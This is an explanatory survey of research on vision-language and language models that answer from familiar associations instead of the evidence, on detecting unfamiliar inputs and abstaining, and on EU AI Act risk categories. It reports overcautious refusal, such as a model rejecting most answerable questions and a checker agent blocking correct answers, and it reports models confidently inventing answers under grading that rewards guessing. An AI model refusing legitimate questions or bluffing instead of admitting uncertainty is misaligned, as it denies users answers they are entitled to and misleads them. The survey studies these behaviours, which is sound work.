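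Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, looked for the parts of the network that determine whether a model answers with the colour in the picture or the object's usual colour. They tested five open models on recoloured objects and kept only cases in which a model correctly named both colours when asked for each. They then copied the values computed for one question into the run for the other to find which attention heads changed the answer. Only 2.5% to 4.8% of heads had a strong effect, mostly in the second half of the network.

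Switching those heads off changed between 68% and 96% of answers about the usual colour to the colour in the picture. It changed only 0.8% to 7.5% of answers about the actual colour. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that the colour in the picture is the default answer, and that the usual colour replaces it only when these few heads supply it.

Ortu and colleagues found that attention favoured the continuation that fitted the picture, while feed-forward blocks favoured the usual one. Both tendencies were strongest in the last layers. Lietzow and colleagues, by contrast, found that feed-forward blocks had much weaker effects than attention heads. The results are compatible because a block can favour an answer without determining the model's output. Both teams place the decision late in the network, but neither studied counting, where models usually give the familiar answer.

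Vo and colleagues investigated why a small open model miscounted legs. They trained a simple classifier on the output of the model's image encoder, and it distinguished four-legged mammals from five-legged ones with 95% accuracy. A similar classifier at the last layer of the language part still reached 89%. But the complete model answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals. They conclude that the image encoder detects the extra leg and the language part overrides it. However, an image generator had added the fifth legs, so the simple classifier may have relied partly on traces of the editing.

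Alzahrani and colleagues tested whether models attend too little to the parts they are counting. In two open models, attention to those parts was 35% and 20% higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. But artificially increasing this attention in 14 models raised accuracy on altered pictures by only 3.3 points on average, even with the best of 12 settings for each model. Too little attention therefore seems to be a minor cause of the errors, or a symptom of something else.

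### Whether the models simply count badly

A model that counts badly could produce many of the same errors. Perfect scores on ordinary pictures don't rule this out, because a model that recognises a puma can answer "four" without counting. In the animal pictures, the familiar number is always one less than the right number, so a model that misses one leg will appear to be answering from memory.

There is good evidence that some models count badly even when no familiar answer exists. The small model that miscounted legs distinguished four plain rectangles from five only 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* describes tests of models including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, in which the best model scored 20.5% at counting three-dimensional blocks. In CounterCount, accuracy on altered pictures was 69% when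 the right answer was two, but 20% when it was seven or more.

Bad counting can't explain why the models' wrong answers are so often the familiar number. In CounterCount, 77% of errors on altered pictures were the familiar count, compared with about a third if the models had picked at random among the three wrong options. The alterations also varied in size, with some as large as a giraffe with five heads, so missing one part would not always give the familiar count.

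The background experiment suggests how the two causes combine. When Vo and colleagues removed the background, the models had fewer cues to the familiar version, and familiar answers fell by 41 points. Correct answers rose by only 21 points, and the other 20 points went to different wrong numbers. A likely explanation is that a poor count leaves a model uncertain, so it falls back on the familiar number.

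Models that count better should rely less on stored knowledge, and one result supports this. Moondream-2B, a very small model that can list the position of each object it counts, got 74% of the altered animals right, compared with 2% for the five leading models that Vo and colleagues tested. Telling ordinary models to locate each leg before counting raised accuracy by less than 1 percentage point, so the instruction does not replace training a model to locate objects.

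### Learned associations in text

Language models can make a similar error on text-only questions. Suppose someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, because that usually makes sense for short distances, even though the car has to be there to be washed. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 500 questions of this type, each with a tempting option that one detail rules out. Error rates were 3.6% for the Gemini model they tested, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek.

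Their other test describes a scientist in terms that fit two people, then adds a fact that excludes one of them. For example, a description might fit both Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein until it adds that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. The mention of relativity can still lead a model to answer "Einstein". Error rates on 2,925 such questions ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting.

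Hu and colleagues also asked the models about the decisive facts separately. The models often answered correctly but still chose the wrong scientist, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain all the errors. The leg-counting result was similar, in that the encoder's output distinguished four legs from five but the model's answer did not.

To explain the errors, Hu and colleagues compare two routes from question to answer. One follows the common association and the other follows the decisive detail. They derive the approximate lower bound

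*P*(wrong) / *P*(right) ≳ (*π*_c / *π*_d) × (*q*_c / *q*_d)

where *π*_c and *π*_d measure how common the two routes were in training, and *q*_c and *q*_d are the probabilities that each route leads to its own answer. If the common route was 100 times as frequent and both lead to their answers equally reliably, the wrong answer is about 100 times as probable.

The derivation assumes that the wording of the question doesn't make either route more plausible than the other. In the earlier card example, the blurred glimpse favoured a heart by 20 to 1, but the person's expectations favoured a spade more strongly. Hu and colleagues' formula has no term for evidence like the glimpse. It therefore describes cases in which the decisive detail has no effect, but can't predict when the detail will have one. Most of the models used the detail correctly for most of the everyday questions.

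People make a comparable mistake when they fail to notice that Moses has replaced Noah in a question. Only the outcome is similar, because the Moses question swaps one name for a similar one, while Hu and colleagues' questions state the decisive detail explicitly.

### People and models on the same pictures

Vo and colleagues also showed their animal pictures to 78 people, which allows a direct comparison with the models. Each person saw five ordinary and five altered animals for a fixed time, then had as long as they liked to answer.

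| Who answered | Correct on altered animals | Familiar number |
|---|---|---|
| People, after 0.2 seconds | 50.0% | 34.4% |
| People, after 0.5 seconds | 70.0% | 17.5% |
| People, after 1 second | 82.9% | 14.3% |
| People, after 2 seconds | 93.8% | 5.0% |
| Five models from 2025 | 2.1% | 94.1% |

When people saw the pictures for 0.2 seconds, about 69% of their wrong answers were the familiar number, compared with about 96% of the models' wrong answers. These measurements show that, given the same pictures, people and models tended to make the same kind of error. But these figures are averages, so they don't establish whether the same animals misled both.

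People and models probably make this error for different reasons. A person who gets only a glimpse may not see all the legs, so the usual number is a sensible guess. The models had the whole picture and no time limit. People were nearly always right after two seconds, while models gained much less from longer reasoning.

CounterCount also gave people and models the same pictures. People scored 98.9% on ordinary pictures and 97.5% on altered ones, but these figures overstate how accurate individuals were, because Alzahrani and colleagues used the most common of 25 answers for each picture. If each person had independently been right only 75% of the time, the group's answer would still have been right more than 99% of the time. Vo and colleagues' experiment offers a fairer comparison because it measured individuals, who still did far better than the models.

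A warning that some images had been altered raised the models' average on altered pictures from 49.5% to 53.8%. It made almost no difference to people, who went from 97.5% to 97.8% and had little room to improve.

Neural networks also assign familiar categories to some images that people find meaningless, such as the patterns that Nguyen and colleagues evolved to fool digit classifiers. But a trick card closely resembles the ordinary card that people mistake it for. The two errors are alike only in that both place something unfamiliar in a familiar category.

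### Speech models as models of listeners

Researchers can control which languages a speech model learns, which is impossible with people. Matusevych, Kamper and colleagues (2021), in *A phonetic model of non-native spoken word processing*, used this control to study why foreign sounds are hard to tell apart. Their network learned to compress a recording of a word into 130 numbers and use them to reproduce a different recording of the same word. It had no information about which individual sounds the words contained.

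Researchers tested the network with two recordings of one word, such as "right", and one recording of a similar word, such as "light". The network was correct if its numbers for the two recordings of "right" were closer together than its numbers for "right" and "light". Guessing would be wrong half the time. A network trained only on Japanese, which does not distinguish "r" from "l", was wrong 25.5% of the time. When English made up 10% of the training data, the error rate fell to 18.6%, and it tended to fall further with more English.

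Matusevych and colleagues compared their network results with a 1981 experiment on Japanese learners of English. Learners with little English were almost guessing between "rock" and "lock", while advanced learners did nearly as well as native speakers. The networks show an effect in the same direction but of a different size, since even the network trained without English was right about three quarters of the time. The networks and the learners were also tested on different recordings.

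The test measures only how well the network separates two sounds. In speech perception experiments, listeners also choose the closest native sound and rate how well the foreign sound fits it. The network does neither, so its errors resemble the effects of assimilation but don't show that it treats "r" and "l" as the same Japanese sound.

In *Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models*, Pouw, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2024) gave Wav2Vec2, a neural network that turns speech into text, the recordings that human listeners had heard. They studied the kind of assimilation in which neighbouring sounds affect each other, as when "clean pan" comes out as "cleam pan". Some of the recordings contained a change that would not occur naturally, such as "cleam spoon".

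In 40% of the sentences with an unnatural change, Wav2Vec2 still wrote the intended word. It sometimes wrote a different real word, transcribing "wep pants" as "wept pants", but it also kept some non-words, such as "greak". Replacing a non-word with a familiar word is close to assimilation as defined for people.

On the same recordings, Wav2Vec2 recovered the intended word more often than the 26 American listeners in the original experiment. But the listeners had a different task. They heard the correct word on its own, then decided whether it occurred in the sentence, which may have made them more alert to a changed sound. The comparison therefore can't establish whether people or the network assimilate more strongly.

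### Learning from exceptions

In the card experiment, people recognised trick cards faster after they had identified one. Models can also adjust to exceptions through *in-context learning*, in which a user puts solved examples in the prompt without changing the model's weights. Wang and colleagues tested this with a set of examples that was, where possible, half ordinary and half altered. The tasks included counting legs, naming colours and identifying the shapes of altered traffic signs.

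With 16 examples, the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, improved by 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 points on ordinary ones. If the examples had only taught it how to format its answers, its scores on both should have improved by similar amounts. A medium-sized version gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. Small versions gained less, and mixing up the answers in their examples made little difference, which suggests that these models hardly used the content of the examples.

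In leg counting, the largest model gained 29 points on altered pictures but lost 6 on ordinary ones. After the examples, the model may have started counting the legs on ordinary animals too, and sometimes miscounted where its stored answer would have been right. This would fit the evidence that models count unreliably.

Both people and models did better after seeing exceptions, but Bruner and Postman measured how long students needed to see a card, while Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on pictures that the models could process in full. The students also had to work out the first trick card for themselves, while the models were given the correct answers. The good-guessing account of the card experiment could apply to both, since a prompt in which half the animals are altered makes another altered animal seem more likely. But neither experiment tested whether this was the cause.

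Examples help some models more than others. Vo and colleagues showed two models an ordinary animal and an altered one, each labelled with its correct leg count. GPT-4.1's accuracy on new altered animals rose from 10% to 25%, but o4-mini's rose only from 0.2% to 1.8%, and some of its replies expressed doubt that the examples were labelled correctly.

The researchers then told both models that the labels had been verified and that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1 reached 61% accuracy. o4-mini gave the familiar number 13% of the time, down from 97%, but its accuracy rose to only 8%, so most of its answers were now other wrong numbers. Some of the card students also gave up a mistaken answer without finding the right one, but unlike o4-mini, they had sensed that something was wrong without being told.

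## Whether models can flag an input as unfamiliar

Unlike a closed-set classifier, a model that writes free text can answer that it doesn't recognise an object or a name. Evidence that models can do this comes in three forms, which people often confuse. A model's internal values may differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. An outside program, called a *probe*, may be able to use those values to tell the inputs apart. Without being asked, the model may also mention that an input is unfamiliar.

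Almost any two inputs, such as a fox and a dog, produce different internal values in a model, but a probe can use the difference only if it follows a pattern that also holds for other unfamiliar inputs. A probe can detect such a pattern even when the model's answers don't reflect it. For example, the small model answered "four" for five-legged animals, but a simple classifier could tell from its internal values which animals had five legs.

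### Known and unknown names inside a model

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied how language models process names they have learned little about. The researchers asked two sizes of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got every fact wrong. The researchers dropped the rest.

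A model computes a list of numbers for each token at each layer. To find meaningful parts of these lists, Ferrando and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each list as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Each pattern is a *direction*, and it is active when it contributes to the sum. The researchers measured how often each direction was active on the last token of known and unknown names, and took the difference. For example, a direction that is active for 90% of unknown players and 10% of known ones scores 0.8 for players. They ranked directions by their lowest score across the four kinds of name, so a direction ranked highly only if it separated known from unknown names in all four.

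The best directions were in the middle layers. One was active for names such as "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another for "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The direction for unknown names was also more often active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. But because of how the researchers sorted the names, the directions indicate whether a model can recall facts about a name, which is not quite the same as whether the name occurred in training.

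To find out whether the directions affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues used *steering*, which adds a multiple of a direction to the model's internal values while it runs. They asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names, some of which it normally declined to answer. Adding the "unknown" direction made it decline nearly all of them, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Without steering, the model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it invented an answer when they added the "known" direction.

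The added values were about twice as large as the model's normal ones, so steering shows what effects the directions can have but not how large those effects usually are. When the researchers altered the weights so that the model could no longer produce the "unknown" direction, it declined to answer far less often, which is better evidence of the direction's usual role. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

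The directions seem to work partly through attention. Some attention heads move facts from the name to the position where the model writes its answer. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones, and adding the "unknown" direction reduced their attention even to known names.

### Names that only seem familiar

Later work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, found a related mechanism and a way it can fail. In conversations, features that lead the model to decline are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the default features stay active and the model declines. If the user asks about Michael Jordan instead, the familiar name suppresses those features and the model answers "basketball".

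When researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous image-recognition paper that he didn't write. The name was familiar, but the model couldn't retrieve a paper he had written. Features for familiar names were weakly active, and when the researchers reduced their activity far enough, the model declined to answer. These features explain only part of the behaviour, because strengthening the features for unknown names was not enough to make the model decline to answer about Michael Jordan.

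*HalluLens* (2025), a set of tests for false statements by language models, includes questions about things that don't exist, such as made-up species and places. In one task, two models from Mistral treated 78% and 76% of the made-up things as real. Larger models generally did better. Models had the most trouble with invented places whose names were based on words that were neither rare nor common. According to *HalluLens*, this is because a model can recognise that it has no information about a rare name, and has enough information about a common one to spot the fake.

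*Popular but Wrong* (2025) reports that when models err, they tend to name something more familiar than the right answer. But in Hu and colleagues' questions about scientists, where models had to choose between two people, they erred less often when the wrong person was the more famous one, so a simple preference for famous names doesn't explain those errors. With a low reasoning setting, Claude's error rate was 17.4% in those cases and 34.2% in the others.

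These results fit together if what matters is how strongly a name is linked to the question. Popular but Wrong found that accuracy depended most on how often the right answer and the subject of the question appeared together. Hu and colleagues likewise suspect that specific associations matter, such as the one between a scientist and a prize. A signal that responds only to the name would miss errors that depend on these associations.

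### Declining to answer, unprompted and when asked

He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, tested whether vision-language models decline questions that a photograph can't answer. Earlier tests often contained clues to which questions were unanswerable. One made questions unanswerable by blanking out table cells, and a probe could identify the altered tables with over 99% accuracy without the question. He and Chen used unedited photographs and removed questions whose wording gave the answer away. Their test set had 300 questions, half of them unanswerable.

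In one condition, the models received only the photograph and the question. In the other, they had to judge, yes or no, whether a viewer could reliably answer the question from the photograph. The table gives results for some of the 11 models.

| Model | Unanswerable questions declined unprompted | Unanswerable questions rejected when asked | Answerable questions accepted when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
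| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 0.0% | 60.3% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.3% | 96.7% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 38.4% |
| Average of 8 open models | 11.4% | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| Average of 3 closed models | 16.3% | 94.9% | 68.4% |

Asking made a very large difference, but partly because it made the models more cautious in general. Claude-Haiku-4.5 rejected nearly every unanswerable question but also 62% of the answerable ones. Suppose a user asks 1,000 questions, of which 100 are unanswerable. At the closed models' average rates, checking each question first would catch about 95 of the 100 but also reject about 284 answerable ones, so three quarters of the rejections would be mistakes. The models still had some ability to tell the questions apart. With both kinds of question weighted equally, the closed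 models were right 81.7% of the time when asked and 57.2% when unprompted, compared with 50% for guessing.

All three closed models are small, cheap versions, so the results may not hold for their developers' strongest models. The experiment also tests for missing evidence rather than novelty. In about half of the unanswerable questions, the relevant part of the picture was too small or blurred, and in 44% something hid it. Nobody can count the legs of a dog hidden behind a wall, even though dogs are familiar. But a question about the colour of an object that no model has ever processed is answerable if the object is in full view.

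### From a probe to an answer

He and Chen also looked inside two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B, for signs of whether a question was answerable. They took each model's internal values at the last token of the prompt, just before it began to respond. They averaged these values separately for answerable and unanswerable training questions, which gave two points, and scored each new question by its position along the line through them.

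In the 3B model, a direction computed from prompts that asked for a judgement of answerability separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.92 on those prompts. The same direction reached 0.90 when the model was simply answering, so the values contained much the same information whether or not the prompt asked about answerability. Yet the model declined only 13% of unanswerable questions when it wasn't asked to judge them.

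To close this gap, He and Chen developed a training method called Rep2Act. The model must first output a token that stands for "answer" or "abstain", then its reasoning, then its reply. Two probabilities determine the first token. One comes from a small classifier that reads the model's deeper layers, and the other from the model's own logits for the two tokens. Rep2Act takes a weighted average of them:

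*P*(answer) = *α* *P*_internal + (1 − *α*) *P*_logits

For the 3B model, *α* is 0.5. If the internal classifier gives 0.3 and the logits give 0.6, the average is 0.45 and the model abstains.

Training penalises the model when the correct token's logit exceeds the wrong token's by less than 1. If an answerable question produces logits of 2.0 for "answer" and 1.6 for "abstain", the lead is 0.4 and the penalty is 0.6. A second penalty applies if the correct reply would be nearly as likely after the wrong token as after the correct one, which discourages the model from choosing "abstain" and then answering anyway.

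Rep2Act raised the 3B model's share of correct decisions to answer or decline from 56.7% to 86.3%, and the 7B model's from 59.3% to 88.7%. Accuracy on ordinary picture questions changed by less than 1 percentage point. Ordinary fine-tuning on suitable examples already brought the 3B model to about 77%, so much of the improvement came from training on unanswerable questions.

The method generalized poorly to other tests. On two benchmarks with different kinds of unanswerable question, the 3B model's decisions were right 56.8% and 55.4% of the time, up from 53.3% and 50.6%. The probe and the training may therefore rely more on signs of particular problems, such as small or hidden objects, than on a general signal that evidence is missing.

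### Larger models and stronger instructions

Stronger models have the same difficulty. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) took exam-style science questions with pictures and made about half of them unanswerable, for example by cropping out the relevant part or adding a contradiction. The table shows how two leading models of 2025 did under different conditions.

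| Condition | GPT-5: unanswerable declined | GPT-5: answerable correct | Claude Sonnet 4.5: unanswerable declined | Claude Sonnet 4.5: answerable correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 4.9% | 68.3% | 1.2% | 60.7% |
| Must also rate its confidence | 39.0% | 62.8% | 26.6% | 57.7% |
| Strong warning against wrong answers | 37.2% | 61.8% | 41.7% | 59.7% |
| A second agent checks the answer | 61.7% | 53.6% | 82.9% | 38.2% |

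Asking GPT-5 to rate its confidence from 1 to 5 made it decline to answer about as often as the warning did. Asking the models to reason step by step made almost no difference. The second agent, which could approve an answer or replace it with "I don't know", caught many more unanswerable questions but also blocked many correct answers.

Across their tests, Madhusudhan and colleagues found that models usually declined to answer when the picture or text was missing altogether. When the input was damaged or contradictory, the models tended to construct an answer from what remained. No system got more than 65% right on both answerable and unanswerable questions. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so these figures illustrate the problem but don't measure how current systems perform.

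### Tests with new objects

Testing for novelty directly is harder because it requires an object that was absent from training. A researcher can check the training set of a cat-or-dog classifier, but *OODBench* (2026) points out that developers of most leading vision-language models don't disclose their training data, so outsiders can't verify that a category is new to a model. The data are also so broad that the boundary between known and unknown categories is unclear. *OODBench* therefore defines unfamiliar inputs by how well training covered them, so even a familiar object can count as unfamiliar when it appears in the background of a picture.

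*What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 37 vision-language models recognised unusual things, using 30,752 images covering 560 concepts. Later models were not always better, and a model could improve overall while getting worse in some categories. A low score means that a model failed to recognise a concept, whether it admitted this or confidently named something else.

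By inventing objects, researchers can test how models handle unfamiliar inputs without knowing what is in their training data. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to create 30 objects meant to resemble nothing real, 30 hybrids (such as a cross between a boar and a toaster) and 30 familiar things. They gave each object a made-up name, such as "blomwich" for a chair. They showed five models each object once with its new name, among similar captioned pictures, and then asked them to caption an altered version.

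All the models used the made-up names most for the invented objects, less for the hybrids and least for the familiar objects, although nobody had asked them whether an object was new. A likely reason is that the invented objects had no existing names to compete with the made-up ones.

The researchers then changed the objects step by step, for example by bending them or removing parts. Models and 30 people rated whether the original and the altered object could share the made-up name. Both were more sensitive to changes in shape than in texture, but the models accepted many altered objects that people rejected. This resembles assimilation to a category the models had only just learned. The models were fairly small or old, and Tür and colleagues checked 100 of the more complex alterations and found 18 unsatisfactory.

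*VLMs Need Words* (2026) suggests why new objects are difficult for vision-language models. The models were much better at matching the same thing across two pictures when they had a name for it, even where their internal values contained enough information to match unnamed things. The paper attributes this to a shortcut in which the model turns pictures into words and compares the words. When an object has no name, such a model has little to compare and may use the nearest name it has.

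None of these experiments measured how often a model, without being asked, identifies an object as unfamiliar. Researchers could test this directly by mixing invented objects with ordinary ones, asking everyday questions such as what each is for, and recording which replies identify the object as unfamiliar. They would also have to count false alarms on the ordinary objects.

### The Moses question and missing knowledge

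People who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark usually know that Noah built it. Psychologists call this error a *semantic illusion*. Listeners fail to use what they know because Moses fits the context well enough that they don't notice the wrong name.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) apply the term *semantic illusion* to language models. They gave general knowledge questions, though not the Moses question, to two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. When a model got a question wrong, they repeated it in up to 30 rephrasings, varying the instructions and the amount of randomness in the output. If any version produced the right answer, they classed the error as a semantic illusion. If none did and the model never expressed doubt, they called it a *confabulation*, a medical term for false memories that fill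 a gap. If none did but the model sometimes expressed doubt, they classed it as *expressed uncertainty*.

Counting a question as corrected if the model answers any one rephrasing correctly is a lenient standard. Among the questions that met it, Gemma typically answered only 17% of the rephrasings correctly and Llama 13%, so some of these successes may have been lucky guesses. The comparison with the Moses question is also loose, because an equivalent rephrasing of that question would still contain the wrong name.

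Kim and colleagues then applied existing methods for detecting false answers. The table gives average scores from seven methods that rely on estimates of uncertainty. Scores range from 0 to 1, and a higher score marks an answer as more likely to be false.

| Type of error | Share of errors, answer-only instructions | Share with an instruction allowing "I don't know" added | Detection score, answer-only | Detection score, "I don't know" allowed |
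|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% | 0.61 | 0.57 |

When an instruction allowed them to say "I don't know", the models expressed uncertainty on most of the questions they had previously answered with confident confabulations. The instruction barely changed the share of semantic illusions.

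The detection methods gave their highest scores to errors where the model expressed doubt in at least one version. A detector is least useful when the reply already contains "I'm not sure". Once the models were allowed to express doubt, the methods missed half of the remaining confabulations. These results are averages over seven methods that varied widely. Methods that used the model's internal values were better at finding confabulations than those that relied on its wording.

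The distinction also affects which remedies work. Under answer-only instructions, these methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside information corrected about 20% of confabulations. Yet Kim and colleagues surveyed papers on false answers by language models and found that only 23% treated detecting such answers as a separate task from estimating uncertainty.

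### Why training rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because developers grade them without penalizing wrong answers. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing always scores at least as well on average as abstaining.

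Suppose two models can each reliably answer 70 out of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 30 and scores 70. The other guesses, gets three right and scores 73, but also gives 27 false answers. A developer who chooses the model with the higher score gets the one that is worse for most uses.

But if a wrong answer loses 4 points, as in Kang and colleagues' experiment with abstention, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores 5*p* − 4 points on average, so guessing helps only if *p* is above 80%. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalising admissions of uncertainty. They think adding a few specialised tests would not be enough while the others still reward guessing.

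Their mathematical argument concerns an earlier stage, when a model learns from a large body of text before any training as an assistant. Consider a classifier that must tell true statements from false ones, on a test with equal numbers of each. Any language model can act as one by accepting the statements to which it gives a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues proved that

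error rate of the model ≥ 2 × error rate of the classifier − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

where |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of true and false statements the model could make, and *δ* measures how badly calibrated it is around the threshold. For birthdays, each person has one true date and 364 false ones, so |*V*|/|*E*| is about 0.003. If the classifier is wrong 15% of the time and *δ* is 0.01, at least 28.7% of the model's statements are false.

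No pattern links people to their birthdays, so a model can't work out a birthday it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues derive from this that a model's error rate on such facts should be at least the share of them that appear only once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result holds even if the training text contains no mistakes.

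False answers are still avoidable, because a model that always outputs "I don't know" never gives one. Such a model would be poorly calibrated as a model of text, so *δ* would be large and the bound would no longer imply any errors. Later training could therefore teach a model to abstain, and Google included examples of declining to answer when it trained Gemma 2.

The grading argument fits He and Chen's results. They similarly suggest that training rewards replies with content, whatever the model's internal values indicate about the evidence. But changing the incentive in the prompt is a weak substitute for changing it in training. Even with a strong warning, GPT-5 answered 63% of Madhusudhan and colleagues' unanswerable questions. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, the model gave three different wrong dates.

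### Whether self-reports reflect internal states

A model that answers "I don't know this person" might be drawing on an internal signal of unfamiliarity or repeating a phrase that usually follows obscure names. One way to tell these apart is to change the signal and see whether the answer changes too.

Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 "Are you sure you know" followed by a name, to be answered yes or no. The model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Adding the "unknown" direction to known names made "yes" less likely, and adding the "known" direction to unknown names made it slightly more likely. The model's explicit claims about what it knows therefore depend partly on this signal, but the effect was modest, even though the same signal could make the model decline nearly every question.

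Declining to answer was a better sign of missing knowledge in Gemma than its reply to a direct question. He and Chen found the reverse with photographs, where direct questions revealed far more than the models' ordinary replies. But those questions were about the picture, not the model. A model can learn from examples which photographs lack the necessary detail, whereas text written by people contains no information about which names a particular model will remember.

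He and Chen's work also suggests that a model can have an internal signal that does not control its reply. One variant of their training pushed the model's internal answerability score during ordinary answering towards the score it had when asked for a judgement. This improved the model's decisions by less than 1 point over similar training without this step.

Internal signals are imperfect guides to errors. In a small chat version of Gemma, Ferrando and colleagues found a direction that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones. It was also active on ordinary text about undisclosed or unknown facts, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. Among questions the model answered rather than refused, the direction distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73, so a model that reported this signal perfectly would still present many wrong answers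 as reliable.

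## How AI regulation sorts systems into risk categories

Laws on AI also use categories to sort AI systems. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, does this with lists. A company that develops a system (a *provider*) checks it against each list, and the result determines the company's duties. A company that uses the system (a *deployer*) has its own duties. Unlike the cat-or-dog classifier, the Act has a *residual class* for systems that no list covers, and it imposes few duties on them.

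The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May 2026, give examples of how to apply the lists. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which adjusted some of the categories and postponed the main duties.

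### A CV-screening tool, step by step

Suppose a company sells employers a tool that scores CVs and ranks job applicants. The table shows how the Act's tests apply to this tool.

| Step | Test | Result for the CV-ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it an AI system? | Yes |
| 2 | Does Article 5 ban the practice? | No |
| 3 | Is it a regulated product, or a safety component of one (Article 6(1) and Annex I)? | No |
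| 4 | Is its intended use on the list in Annex III? | Yes, under employment |
| 5 | Does an exemption in Article 6(3) apply? | No, because the tool evaluates people |
| 6 | Do the transparency duties in Article 50 apply? | Only if it also chats with people or generates content |

Steps 3 to 5 make the tool *high-risk*, the category with the heaviest duties short of a ban.

The definition in step 1 depends on inference, which means that an AI system works out from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. A tool that learned from past hiring decisions how to score CVs meets this definition. The European Commission points out that some automated decision-making software does not meet it. A hand-written rule that rejects every applicant without a driving licence would probably fall outside the Act, even if it turned away more people than the AI tool.

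Article 5 bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in the workplace. It does not ban ranking CVs, but the ban on emotion recognition would apply, with limited exceptions, if the provider added a feature that inferred employees' emotions at work. Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

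Step 3 concerns products that EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. Recruitment software is not such a product.

Annex III of the EU AI Act names eight areas, such as education, law enforcement and employment, and lists specific uses within each. The employment list covers recruitment, including filtering CVs and evaluating candidates. An unlisted use is not high-risk under Annex III, even if it falls within one of the eight areas.

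Step 4 depends only on the tool's *intended purpose*, which the provider sets out in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. Having a person make the final decision doesn't remove the tool from the category, because its purpose stays the same. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service doesn't remove it either if the provider's advertising promotes that use. If a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as intended.

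### Exemptions and profiling

A system on the Annex III list is exempt if it does one of four limited jobs:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
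- It prepares material for a later assessment.

The European Commission wants providers to read these conditions narrowly. But a system that meets one of them needs no further assessment of its risk, and can be exempt even if some remains.

No exemption applies to *profiling*, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone. A tool that ranks job applicants profiles them. *Employment Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, concludes that this rule prevents many tools used in hiring and managing staff from qualifying for the exemptions.

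Small differences in what a tool does can change its category. Most of the examples below come from McCann FitzGerald's summary of the draft guidelines.

| Tool | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks applicants | High-risk | It evaluates people |
| Puts CVs in a searchable database without scoring them | Listed but exempt | It only organises material |
| Checks past hiring decisions for bias, using anonymised data | Listed but exempt | It does not affect live decisions |
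| Looks for unusual hiring decisions and evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics | High-risk | It profiles the recruiters |
| Helps applicants tailor their own CVs | Not high-risk | It assists candidates, not employers |
| Answers new employees' questions about company policies | Not high-risk, but users must know it is AI | It does not influence hiring |

A provider can't avoid the high-risk category by dividing a ranking tool into modules that would each be exempt. If one module extracts qualifications, another compares them with the job description and a third orders the results, the European Commission treats the three as one system. The same applies to AI agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

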